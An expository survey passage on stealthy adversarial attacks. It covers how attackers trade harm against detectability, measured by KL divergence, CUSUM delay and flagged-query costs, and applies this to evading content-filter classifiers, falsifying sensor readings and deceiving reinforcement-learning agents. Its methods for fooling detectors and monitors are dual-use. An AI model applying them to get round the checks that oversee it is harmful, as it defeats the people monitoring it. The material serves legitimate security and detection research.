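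Russo and Proutiere argue that limiting the size of an attack's changes does not guarantee stealth, for two reasons. Whether a change is noticed depends on the detection method, which a size limit does not take into account. A size limit also ignores the system's dynamics, which determine how the system normally changes over time.

A small change to an electricity meter's reading can be easier to detect than a large one. Suppose a household uses between 0 and 30 units a day, and its meter read 5,000 yesterday. The family is away today and uses nothing, but an attacker changes the reading to 4,999. The change is only one unit, yet it proves that something is wrong, because the meter cannot run backwards. Now suppose the family is at home and uses 12 units, and the attacker changes the reading from 5,012 to 5,022. This change is ten times as large but harder to detect, because 22 units is an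 ordinary day's use. A limit of 5 units on the size of changes would allow the first attack and forbid the second.

A defender who only checks that each reading lies between 4,000 and 6,000 would miss both attacks. A defender who compares each reading with the previous one would catch the first attack but miss the second.

If the family uses 6 units the next day, the true reading is 5,018, which is below the second attacker's false reading of 5,022. Stopping the attack then would take no effort, but the drop would expose it, so the attacker has to keep altering readings until real use catches up.

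The reading of 4,999 has probability zero without an attack, so its log-likelihood ratio is infinite. In a warehouse simulation, Russo and Proutiere had to avoid this problem by preventing their size-limited attacker from causing stock changes that could never happen normally. They then compared it with an attacker that limited the statistical evidence it produced instead of the size of its changes. The two attacks did similar harm, but the best available detector took roughly three times as long to detect the second one.

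People seem to be sensitive to this difference too. In a small study in *Illusory Attacks* (2022), ten participants watched sequences from two simulated tasks, a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart, and judged whether each sequence was genuine. All the attacks had the same limit on size. Participants judged sequences under two older kinds of attack to be false more than 80% of the time, compared with 32% for attacks designed to produce believable sequences. They could not tell the believable sequences from unattacked ones.

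### Flagged and unflagged queries

A defender may detect a black-box attacker before the attack succeeds, because the attacker first has to submit many trial inputs, or queries. Researchers have usually measured effort by the total number of queries. The first black-box attack on images that used only the model's decisions needed over 100,000, and later attacks reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

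Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this total is the wrong cost when the classifier is there to filter out forbidden material. A person can upload a thousand holiday photographs to a social network without arousing suspicion. But if the filter flags an upload as forbidden, the network may restrict or suspend the account. They therefore propose

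$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter flags, $c_0$ is the small cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger additional cost of a flagged one.

They measured five existing attacks on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged whenever the classifier gave the answer the attacker wanted to avoid. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. The attacks that made fewer queries in total also had fewer flagged, so ranking attacks by total queries had at least put them in the right order.

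That changed once Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to avoid flags. The new versions had 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but often made far more queries overall. In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, one of the original attacks typically made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. Measured by total queries, it took 38% more effort, but fewer than half as many of its queries were flagged.

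The trade-off was much less favourable for HopSkipJump, another existing attack. The original typically made about 950 flagged queries and 800 unflagged ones, while the redesigned version made about 610 flagged queries and 1.1 million unflagged ones. The redesign is worthwhile only if a flagged query is far worse for the attacker than an unflagged one.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, generalised the problem to any ratio between the two costs. An unflagged query costs 1 and a flagged one costs $c^*$. Counting all queries equally means setting $c^* = 1$, and counting only flagged queries means letting $c^*$ go to infinity. For the two versions of HopSkipJump, the choice of $c^*$ makes a large difference:

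| Cost of a flagged query, $c^*$ | Total cost, original | Total cost, redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,750 | 1.1 million |
| 240 | 230,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 950,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10,000 | 9.5 million | 7.2 million |

The redesigned attack becomes cheaper only when a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one.

Nobody outside the platforms knows the real ratio. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of two social networks that it is between 1,000 and 10,000, which leaves the comparison undecided. Salmani and colleagues give an example with a much lower ratio. If a network allows each account 2,400 posts a day and suspends it after ten violations, 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. A million unflagged queries use up about 400, if each account is used for only one day's allowance. A flagged query then uses up as much of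 an account as 240 unflagged ones, and the redesigned attack needs more than five times as many accounts as the original.

Salmani and colleagues then designed attacks that take the ratio as an input. In some settings, these attacks improved on existing ones by up to 40%.

Both formulas add the same penalty for every flag. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues doubt that real defenders behave like this. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), they reply to Debenedetti and colleagues that even a few hundred flagged queries would be plenty to alert a defender. Login systems already lock an account after a few wrong passwords. If ten flags are enough to start an investigation, it makes little difference whether the attacker would have caused 950 or 610, and a threshold describes the attacker's penalty better than a sum.

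Besides flags, a defender can look for similar queries, because an attacker's successive trial inputs are usually almost identical, which is unusual for ordinary users. Eykholt and colleagues tested a detector that compares each query with the 50 before it. It caught 87 to 93% of attacks on a classifier trained to resist them, and it raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice recordings. However, attackers who mixed in enough unrelated queries almost always escaped it. Effort is usually measured by the number of queries, so these attackers made themselves harder to detect by spending more effort.

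### When effort and detectability rank attacks in the same order

Effort reliably indicates which attack is harder to detect when attacks differ only in the size of the change, as with the bird photographs. Suppose detectability is roughly $k$ times effort, where $k$ depends on the kind of change. Among attacks with the same $k$, the one that takes less effort is always harder to detect. If $k$ differs, this is still true as long as the efforts differ by a larger factor than the values of $k$. For the cat, changes around the eyes were about 1.7 times as noticeable as scattered changes of the same size, so a scattered change had to be more than about 1.7 times as large to be easier to see.

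For $k$ to be the same for every attack, the defender has to compare the data with the same reference that the attacker uses to measure effort, and has to give each change the same weight. A person who pays more attention to eyes than to background does not weight changes equally. The system's normal variation must also be the same wherever and whenever the attacker might act, and wide enough that no permitted change produces data that could never occur normally. Chen and Zhu's attack on forecasts meets these conditions if the random disturbances are independent and normally distributed with constant variance. The squared effort of each nudge is then proportional to the KL divergence it causes. For repeated queries, the total number of queries is a fair guide to the risk of detection if every attack has about the same share of its queries flagged and the defender looks at nothing else.

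These conditions are harder to meet when the attacker optimises, because an attacker who minimises effort looks for the kind of change that does the most harm per unit of effort, regardless of its $k$. Against UCB, that kind of change was very conspicuous.

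## How can detectability itself be written as a cost?

An attacker who wants to avoid detection would ideally use the error rates of the defender's best test as a cost. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, note that these rates are usually hard to calculate for each possible attack. Like several earlier groups, they instead use the KL divergence $D(P\|Q)$, where $P$ again describes the data under attack and $Q$ normal data. The divergence is easier to work with, and it bounds how well any test can detect the attack.

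### What a small divergence guarantees

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a defender misses the fewest attacks at a given false-alarm rate by calculating the log-likelihood ratio of all the data and raising the alarm if it exceeds a threshold. If the defender instead ignores the data and raises alarms at random, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed attack sum to 1. The attacker therefore wants this sum to stay close to 1 even when the defender uses the likelihood-ratio test.

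Every test reduces the data to a yes or a no, and discarding detail cannot increase KL divergence. In the coin example, 100 tosses have a divergence of 2.0, and the alarm probabilities of the 59-head test (62% for the loaded coin and 4% for the fair one) have a divergence of about 1.3. No test of 100 tosses can catch the loaded coin 90% of the time with 1% false alarms, because that would require a divergence of 3.8.

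Two inequalities turn this argument into limits on the sum of the errors. If $A$ is the set of data on which the defender raises the alarm, and $A^c$ is all other data, then

$$Q(A) + P(A^c) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\|Q)} \qquad \text{(Pinsker)},$$

$$Q(A) + P(A^c) \ge \tfrac12\, e^{-D(P\|Q)} \qquad \text{(Bretagnolle–Huber)}.$$

Pinsker's inequality is more useful when the divergence is small. A single toss has a divergence of 0.02, so the two error probabilities sum to at least 0.90. This means that a test can flag the loaded coin at most 10 percentage points more often than the fair one. Raising the alarm on heads reaches this limit, since it flags the loaded coin 60% of the time and the fair one 50% of the time.

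At a divergence of 2, Pinsker's limit reaches zero and rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit is always above zero, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that it becomes the stronger of the two at a divergence of about 1.6. For 100 tosses, it guarantees that any test's errors sum to at least 0.07. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the limit's factor of one half to 0.69, which raises the guaranteed sum to 0.09. The best test's errors sum to 0.31, so an attacker who relies on these inequalities overestimates the risk of detection.

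The *Chernoff–Stein lemma* describes what happens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the defender keeps the probability of a missed detection below some fixed level. After $k$ independent observations, the lowest achievable false-alarm probability is then roughly $e^{-kD}$, where $D$ is the divergence per observation. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the defender needs about 340 more tosses to make false alarms a thousand times rarer. For the 70% coin, 84 are enough. (Patil and colleagues give the lemma with the two errors exchanged, which in general requires $D(Q\|P)$ instead. For a constant bias in normally distributed noise, the two divergences are equal.)

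### How long until the alarm?

So far the defender has tested one batch of data. In a running system, the defender doesn't know when an attack might begin and has to decide after every observation whether to raise the alarm. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. The defender sets a minimum average time between false alarms, $\gamma$, and tries to minimize the average delay between the start of an attack and the alarm, assuming the worst starting time.

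The standard solution is the CUSUM procedure. The defender keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios, sets it back to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$. Without an attack the total tends to fall, and the chance of a climb to $h$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-h}$, so a threshold of about $\ln\gamma$ keeps false alarms rare enough. During an attack, the total rises on average by the KL divergence per observation, $I$. The delay is therefore approximately

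$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

Russo and Proutiere used this law to define detectability for the attacks on controllers described earlier. Their measure, the *information rate* $I$, is the KL divergence between what the system does next with the altered instruction and what it would have done with the original, averaged over the situations that arise during the attack. If the attacker halves $I$, the best detector takes about twice as long to detect the attack.

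The law is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms and a fixed attack. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work with a continuously monitored signal, for which exact formulas exist. If the attack adds a constant push of $\mu$ per unit of time to noise with variance 1 per unit of time, then

$$\text{time to false alarm} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^h - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right).$$

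Suppose the defender accepts one false alarm every 10,000 days on average, and knows how large the push would be:

| Push per day | Information rate | Delay by the simple law | Exact delay | Total push before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 115 days | 71 days | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 461 | 217 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 0.00045 | 20,000 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 | 5,637 | 56 |

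The simple law ranks the attacks correctly but overstates the detection delay. In the last two rows, the predicted delay is impossibly long, because a detector that raises a false alarm every 10,000 days on average cannot take longer than that, on average, to detect an attack.

Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker *covert* if the detection delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of its logarithm. An attacker who knows $\gamma$ can do this by keeping the push at or below the order of $1/\sqrt\gamma$, and the total push before the alarm is largest at about that order. A stricter limit on false alarms then adds more than a little delay, because the attacker adapts to it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the classical logarithmic law also fails against such an attacker when observations arrive one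 at a time.

### When squared effort measures detectability

In one important case, KL divergence is the squared effort that Zhu and others were already using. Patil and colleagues study a system with a natural disturbance $w_t$ in the form of Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of independent, normally distributed noise. The attacker adds a bias $\theta_t$, so that the system receives $dv_t = \theta_t\,dt + dw_t$. The log-likelihood ratio then has two parts, and its average is

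$$D(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \theta_t^\top dw_t + \frac12\int_0^T \|\theta_t\|^2 dt\right] = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \|\theta_t\|^2 dt.$$

The first part, the bias multiplied by the noise, averages to zero because the attacker chooses the bias at each moment before that moment's noise occurs. The remainder is half the expected integral of the squared effort.

If a single observation has noise $z$ with variance 1 and the attacker adds $u$, the log-likelihood ratio of the result is $uz + u^2/2$. Its average, the divergence, is $u^2/2$. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the divergence is $u^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

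In the two-step example, suppose honest ratings now scatter around 0 with a variance of 1, and the attacker adds a predetermined amount to each rating. The product's score becomes random, but its average does not change. If the divergence is $D$, the best test's two error probabilities sum to $2\Phi(-\sqrt{D/2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Average final score | Effort | KL divergence | Pinsker's limit on the sum of errors | Actual sum for the best test |
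|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.91 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

For the attack in the first row, the best test multiplies the first rating by 0.4 and the second by 0.8, adds the results, and raises the alarm if the total is above 0.4. The probability of each type of error is then about 33%, compared with about 19% for the attack that moves the score all the way to 1.

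Unlike plain effort, the divergence depends on how much the clean data vary. The attack in the last row would have a divergence of 0.4 if honest ratings had a standard deviation of 2, and 160 if the standard deviation were 0.1.

The identity depends on the attacker not seeing the noise first. Suppose an attacker sees each honest rating and replaces it with its negative. The average squared change is 4 per rating, yet the divergence is zero, because the bell curve is symmetric and the altered ratings have the same distribution as honest ones. (This would not move the average score, so the attacker in the example has no use for it.)

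Patil and colleagues also assume that the defender can observe the disturbance, but in many systems the defender has only noisy sensor readings. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) shows that detectability then depends only on the bias that remains in the defender's prediction errors. For example, an attacker who heats a room by one degree and makes the thermometer read one degree too low spends effort on both changes but leaves no bias in those errors.

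### How much harm does a level of stealth allow?

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, used the Chernoff–Stein lemma to define stealth independently of any particular detector. An attack is *$\epsilon$-stealthy* if no detector that keeps missed detections below a fixed level can make its false-alarm probability shrink faster than $e^{-\epsilon k}$ over $k$ observations. Every $\epsilon$-stealthy attack has a long-run KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ per observation. Any attack within this bound is also $\epsilon$-stealthy if the attacked data are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run settle to the same values as averages over many runs. An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector can do better than a random guess, which requires zero divergence.

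An attack can raise the divergence rate in two ways. It can change the distribution of individual prediction errors, for example by making them larger than usual, or it can make successive errors related. If high errors tend to follow high errors, the attack is detectable even when each error looks normal on its own.

Bai and colleagues then calculated the worst harm that an $\epsilon$-stealthy attacker can do to a linear system with normally distributed noise. The controller estimates the system's state with a Kalman filter, which predicts each sensor reading and uses the prediction error to correct its estimate. The attacker replaces the controller's instructions, so the estimates become less accurate. Let $r$ be the average squared prediction error during the attack divided by its usual value. With one sensor, stealth requires

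$$\tfrac12\,(r - 1 - \ln r) \le \epsilon,$$

and the harm is $r - 1$, the increase in squared error as a fraction of the usual squared prediction error:

| $\epsilon$ | Largest increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 1 | 351% |
| 10 | 2,319% |

By this measure, a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm. But the harm rises steeply from zero, at first as about $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so the first small departures from perfect stealth gain the attacker the most. If the defender forces $\epsilon$ down by a factor of 100, from 0.1 to 0.001, the harm falls only by a factor of about 12. When $\epsilon$ is large, the harm grows in proportion to it.

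No attacker can exceed this limit, however much of the system's state they can observe. Bai and colleagues found an attack that reaches it in systems where suitable inputs can produce any desired pattern of sensor readings. In other systems, the strongest attack they found falls somewhat short of the limit.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, asked the reverse question of how low the divergence rate can be if the attacker must cause a certain amount of harm. For a stable system with one state variable and outputs unrelated over time, their formula gives the same curve as the table.

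### A limit or a penalty?

An attacker can treat detectability as a limit, doing as much harm as possible while keeping the information rate at or below $\epsilon$. It can also treat detectability as a penalty, maximising harm minus $\lambda$ times the divergence. Patil and colleagues use a penalty, which in their setting becomes a running cost of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta_t\|^2$ at each moment that the usual control methods can handle.

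In a smooth problem, limiting the divergence and adding it to the cost often lead to the same attacks. In the two-step example, a limit of 0.4 on the divergence gives the attack that moves the score halfway, and so does a weight of 3.2 on the squared miss. The limit is easier to interpret because it translates directly into error rates or a delay, while the weight depends on the units in which the attacker measures harm.

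Russo and Proutiere found a case in which penalizing detectability and limiting it give different results. In their warehouse simulation, they trained an attacker with a penalty and allowed it only deterministic rules, which always make the same change in the same situation. The attack had an information rate of about 0.56 when the penalty weight was below about 12, and a rate of zero when the weight was higher. Because no weight produced a rate in between, an attacker with a limit of 0.2 could not have found a suitable attack this way.

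An attacker who uses randomised rules under a limit on detectability can reach intermediate levels of harm by making a harmful change only some of the time. Randomising also helps to hide the attack, because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average divergence of its parts and is usually less.

A penalty can also fail to restrain the attacker. For the single-sensor system in the table, the attacker maximises

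$$(r-1) - \frac{\lambda}{2}(r - 1 - \ln r), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 2}.$$

The best attack increases the squared error by 100% when $\lambda = 4$, by 400% when $\lambda = 2.5$ and by 2,000% when $\lambda = 2.1$. At 2 or below there is no best attack, because the attacker always gains more from further harm than it loses to the penalty on the extra divergence. Russo and Proutiere found a similar threshold for linear systems, where an optimal attack exists only while the weight on harm stays below a critical value. A limit on the divergence always keeps the harm finite here, so a small error in the limit matters much less than a small error in $\lambda$ near the threshold.

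### When the first alarm ends the attack

KL divergence suits an attacker who doesn't know the defender's test. An attacker who does know it can use the risk of an alarm directly. Suppose the attack ends at the first alarm, and let $q_t$ be the probability of an alarm at step $t$ if there has been none before. The chance of getting through all the steps is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{no alarm}) = \sum_{t} \ln(1 - q_t).$$

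The attacker can treat detection as a running cost of $-\ln(1-q_t)$ per step, where $q_t$ is the risk of an alarm at step $t$. One push with a 40% risk of an alarm has a cost of 0.51 and leaves a 60% chance of going undetected. Seven pushes with a 5% risk each have a total cost of 0.36 and leave a 70% chance. If both options do the same harm, the seven small pushes are the better choice.

These figures fit a simple detector that raises the alarm whenever a reading is more than 1.88 standard deviations above its usual average. Without an attack, this happens for 3% of readings. A push of 1.62 standard deviations raises the risk to 40%, and a push one seventh as large raises it only to 5%. But dividing the push further does not always help:

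| Number of equal pushes | Alarm risk per push | Chance of no alarm | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 9% | 75% | 0.44 |
| 7 | 5% | 70% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 48% | 0.07 |

A false alarm ends the attack just as a correct one does, so every extra step carries at least a 3% risk of ending it. The best plan here is three pushes. An attacker who minimised KL divergence would keep dividing the push into ever smaller steps, because the divergence measures only how different the attack looks from normal operation, which includes false alarms.

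If each push does harm as soon as it succeeds, the attacker cares about the harm done before the alarm as well as about reaching the end. A constant risk of an alarm at each step then works like a discount factor. With a 5% risk per step, harm at the tenth step counts for $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its full value.

For many detectors, the risk of detection also depends on the past. Under CUSUM, a push that is safe when the running total is near zero may trigger the alarm when the total is high, so the attacker's state has to include the total.

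### Where KL divergence misleads

The Chernoff–Stein lemma and the simple law for the delay describe long runs. Patil and colleagues warn that KL divergence may not be an appropriate measure of stealth over short runs, and leave finding a better one to future work. The Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities hold for runs of any length, but they give only lower bounds on the errors, so two attacks with the same divergence can still differ in how often the best test catches them.

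Using divergence as the cost also assumes that the defender knows exactly what the attack would look like. In the two-step example, the best test weights the ratings by 0.4 and 0.8 because those are the attacker's pushes. A real defender has to estimate the attack from the same data used to detect it. The usual method is a *generalised likelihood-ratio test*, in which the defender finds the attack that best explains the data and checks how much better it fits than the assumption of no attack.

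Many defenders use cruder tests, such as the common chi-squared detector, which adds up the squares of recent prediction errors. Zhou and Hu show that as readings arrive more and more often, this detector in effect comes to measure only how jagged the signal is, and misses a steady drift completely. An attacker who faces such a detector but plans for the best possible one does less harm than they could. Underestimating the detector is more dangerous for the attacker, because if the defender has a second thermometer that the attacker doesn't know about, the true divergence may be far higher than the calculated one.

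In systems without noise, even a tiny change can have infinite divergence. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, $u^2/(2\sigma^2)$ grows without limit for any fixed push. A penalty or limit on the divergence then rules out every visible change, whether small or large. The only undetectable attacks on a noiseless system are those that change its internal state without affecting the defender's measurements.

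Continuous monitoring causes a similar problem in noisy systems. Patil and colleagues show that if an attacker changes the size of the noise at all, a defender who sees the whole continuous signal can detect the change with certainty. If the defender sees separate readings instead, doubling the variance of the noise produces a divergence of only 0.15 per reading.

A low divergence guarantees that an attack is hard to detect, but even an attack with infinite divergence can still be likely to escape detection. Suppose an attacker leaves an electricity meter alone 99% of the time and otherwise makes it run backwards. The divergence is infinite, but the best test misses the attack in 99% of cases.

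## What do the best attacks look like when harm, effort and detectability are all priced?

Penalizing detectability does not restrain an attacker who can hide completely. Zhou and Hu therefore penalize effort separately, and calculate the best attack on a controller that uses sensor readings to steer a system.

### Three separate terms

Their attacker can push the system itself and can also falsify the sensor readings. In the heated room, this means a hidden heater and a tampered thermometer. Write $\rho_t$ for the push and $\tau_t$ for the error added to the reading. With one state variable and one sensor, the attacker minimises

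$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\int_0^T (h\Delta_t+\tau_t)^2\,dt}_{\text{detectability}} \;-\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\int_0^T \big[q(x_t-r_t)^2+s\,u_t^2\big]\,dt}_{\text{harm}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{p}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\int_0^T \rho_t^2\,dt}_{\text{effort}}.$$

The detectability term is the KL divergence of the controller's prediction errors from their normal behaviour. Here $\sigma$ is the sensor noise, and $h$ converts the state into a sensor reading (1 for a thermometer). The variable $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the controller's temperature estimate and the one that somebody who knew about the attack would make from the same readings. When the false reading exactly offsets this gap, $h\Delta_t+\tau_t=0$ and the readings look normal.

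Harm is the controller's cost, made up of the squared distance between the state $x_t$ and its target $r_t$ and the squared control input $u_t$. The attacker wants this cost to be large, so it has a minus sign.

The effort term covers only the attacker's interference with the system itself. Zhou and Hu reason that falsifying a sensor usually takes little effort, while interfering with the system takes a lot. Only the detectability term limits the false sensor readings.

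### Why effort still needs a price

Suppose an insulated room will be 1 degree too warm without any attack. The attacker adds $\rho$ degrees with the hidden heater and lowers the thermometer reading by the same amount, so detectability is zero for any $\rho$. Without an effort term, the attacker tries to minimise $-\lambda(1+\rho)^2$, which has no minimum because more heat always does more harm.

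With an effort of $\tfrac12\rho^2$, the best push is

$$\rho = \frac{2\lambda}{1-2\lambda}.$$

This gives a quarter of a degree when $\lambda=0.1$, one degree when $\lambda=0.25$ and four degrees when $\lambda=0.4$. At $\lambda=0.5$ or above there is again no best attack, because the effort term is too small to offset the attacker's gain from extra harm.

Zhou and Hu's full problem also has no solution without the effort term, because the objective then changes linearly with the push at each moment and the attacker can always gain by pushing harder. With the effort term, Zhou and Hu can again guarantee a solution only for attacks up to a certain length, and a larger weight on harm may shorten that length.

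### Hiding a push behind a false reading

A false reading on its own always leaves a trace. Suppose the thermometer suddenly reads 19 while the room stays at 20. The controller predicted 20, so the false reading produces a prediction error. In an insulated room, the controller's temperature estimate gradually falls to match the false reading and the errors return to normal, but the early errors remain on record. The attack is "always detectable" only in the sense that the divergence is above zero, so a defender may still miss a small or brief trace.

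An attacker who chooses the false readings well can keep the alarm very brief. In simulations from *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), an optimised constant bias pushed the detector's statistic above the alarm threshold at first, but it soon fell back and stayed below. A randomly chosen bias that did similar harm kept the statistic above the threshold. A defender who waits for a sustained alarm would therefore miss the optimised bias, though acting on a single alarm would catch both.

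A push on the system leaves no trace only if it moves something that the sensors don't measure, directly or indirectly. For example, an attacker could warm an attic that has no thermometer and does not affect the rooms below. In both systems that Zhou and Hu simulated, the sensors measure the whole state, so a push alone would show up in the readings. The best attack therefore does harm with the push, which takes more effort, and conceals it with false readings, which take less.

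### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Zhou and Hu compared an attacker that fixes the whole plan in advance with one that chooses each push after seeing the latest readings. The adaptive attacker must still fix the false readings in advance, because otherwise it would base them on readings it had already falsified, and the solution method would no longer work.

In one simulation, the controller tried to keep a drifting quantity near zero. As the weight on harm increased, the attacks moved the true state further from its normal path, while the controller's estimate of it hardly changed. Detectability rose by orders of magnitude but remained extremely small. The adaptive attack did more harm than the fixed one. Both used almost the same false readings, but the adaptive attack's pushes varied much more because they responded to events. A simulation of a controller following a moving target in two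 dimensions gave similar results.

Both attacks did more harm than random noise or a sine wave and were harder to detect, but noise and sine waves are weak baselines. The sine-wave attack adds $\sin(8\pi t)$ to the system and subtracts the same wave from the sensor reading. The added wave oscillates so fast that its effects largely cancel out, and by itself it displaces the state by less than 0.08. The sensor reading, however, is wrong by up to 1, so most of the falsification hides nothing and only makes the attack easier to detect.

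### Why random pushes do better

Zhou and Hu's attacks contain no randomness beyond what the adaptive attacker gets from the readings. Russo and Proutiere showed that an attacker can do better by deliberately adding randomness. Their attacker alters the controller's instructions to minimise the information rate minus $\lambda$ times the average squared deviation of the state, with no penalty for effort.

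Suppose a thermostat measures the temperature exactly and removes half of any deviation each hour, and random disturbances then add a variance of 1. If the temperature is on target, a fixed push whose square is 0.1 and a random push with a variance of 0.1 add equally to the expected squared deviation. The fixed push has a divergence of 0.05, and the random push has one of 0.0023, about a twentieth as much. The random push is less visible because it looks like slightly larger ordinary disturbances.

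Russo and Proutiere calculated the best attack whose pushes follow a bell curve. For this thermostat, their formulas reduce to a simple rule. The attacker multiplies the share of each deviation that survives the hour, and the variance of the disturbances, by the same factor:

| Weight $\lambda$ on harm | Share of a deviation left after an hour | Variance of disturbances | Average squared deviation | Information rate |
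|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 50% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 58% | 1.16 | 1.76 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 73% | 1.46 | 3.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.12 | 87% | 1.74 | 7.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.124 | 94% | 1.88 | 15.8 | 1.64 |

At the information rate in the third row, an attacker limited to fixed rules could reach an average squared deviation of only 2.76, compared with 3.12 for the random attack.

The attacker mostly weakens the thermostat's corrections and lets ordinary disturbances cause the harm. At a weight of 0.125, deviations would stop shrinking, and for larger weights no optimal attack exists. In the two-dimensional system that Russo and Proutiere simulated, the corresponding limit was about 0.373. As the weight approached this limit, the controlled system came close to instability and the attack became steadily easier to detect.

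Randomness helps the attacker only if the defender sees separate readings. Patil and colleagues showed that under continuous monitoring, any change in the size of the noise reveals the attacker. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) uses randomness differently, in an attack that makes the victim uncertain about how its actions change the world. It sets no limit on how detectable the attack can be.

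### The least detectable way to cause a given loss

In the simulation, the warehouse held at most 35 items and demand averaged six a day. The size-limited attacker could change each order by up to three items. The attacker whose changes took about three times as long to detect had to keep the information rate at or below 0.21.

The attacker can also start from a loss it wants to cause and look for the least detectable way to cause it. Let $\xi(s,a,b)$ be the share of days on which the stock is $s$, the manager orders $a$ and the attacker changes the order to $b$. The problem is then

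$$\min_{\xi\ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a,b}\xi(s,a,b)\,D\big(P(\cdot|s,b)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{s,a,b}\xi(s,a,b)\,r(s,a)\le R,\qquad \sum_b \xi(s,a,b)=\pi(a|s)\sum_{s',a',b'}P(s|s',b')\,\xi(s',a',b'),\qquad \sum_{s,a,b}\xi(s,a,b)=1.$$

Here $P(\cdot|s,b)$ gives the probabilities of tomorrow's stock, $\pi(a|s)$ is the manager's policy, $r(s,a)$ is the manager's average reward and $R$ is the level the attacker wants to reduce it to. The middle condition makes the shares consistent from one day to the next. The attacker must also rule out any change to an order that could lead to a stock level that is normally impossible.

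Everything except $\xi$ is a number the attacker can calculate beforehand, so this is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The solution also gives the attack policy, which sends $b$ in place of $a$ with probability $\xi(s,a,b)/\sum_{b'}\xi(s,a,b')$.

In a simplified example that ignores effects on later days, trimming an order causes the manager a loss of 1 and has a divergence of 0.05, while cancelling it causes a loss of 4 and has a divergence of 0.5. An attacker who wants an average loss of 2 could cancel half of the orders and leave the rest alone, for an average divergence of 0.25. Cancelling a third and trimming the rest causes the same average loss with an average divergence of only 0.20, so this mixture is the linear program's solution.

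These figures overstate the attacker's risk of detection because they are calculated as if the defender knew which alteration to test for in each order, while the real defender sees only the stock. Russo and Proutiere use this upper bound because the exact information rate makes the general attack problem much harder to solve.

The program needs an unknown for every combination of stock, order and altered order. If orders also range from 0 to 35, that makes about 47,000 unknowns, which is manageable. A simulated robot whose state consists of 17 continuous measurements has far too many combinations to list.

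### A false world for the victim to act in

Franzmeyer and colleagues used reinforcement learning for such systems in *Illusory Attacks*. Their attacker changes only what the victim observes. An attack is $\epsilon$-illusory if it reduces the victim's reward as far as possible while keeping the KL divergence at or below $\epsilon$. The divergence compares whole sequences of observations and actions, because the observations might each look normal even when their order does not.

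They put the distribution of normal behavior first in the divergence, the reverse of the order used by Russo and Proutiere. The order matters when an attack occasionally produces something that never happens in normal operation. For the electricity meter that runs backwards 1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01 in this order instead of infinite, which better reflects how rarely a defender would see anything wrong.

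A *perfect* illusory attack has a divergence of zero, so no test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing. In the simplest example, the world starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise, and the victim must choose an action to suit the state. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the victim's average reward from 1 to 0. But the victim then sees A two thirds of the time and can tell something is wrong. A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim still sees A a third of the time, as usual, and its average reward falls to 1/6.

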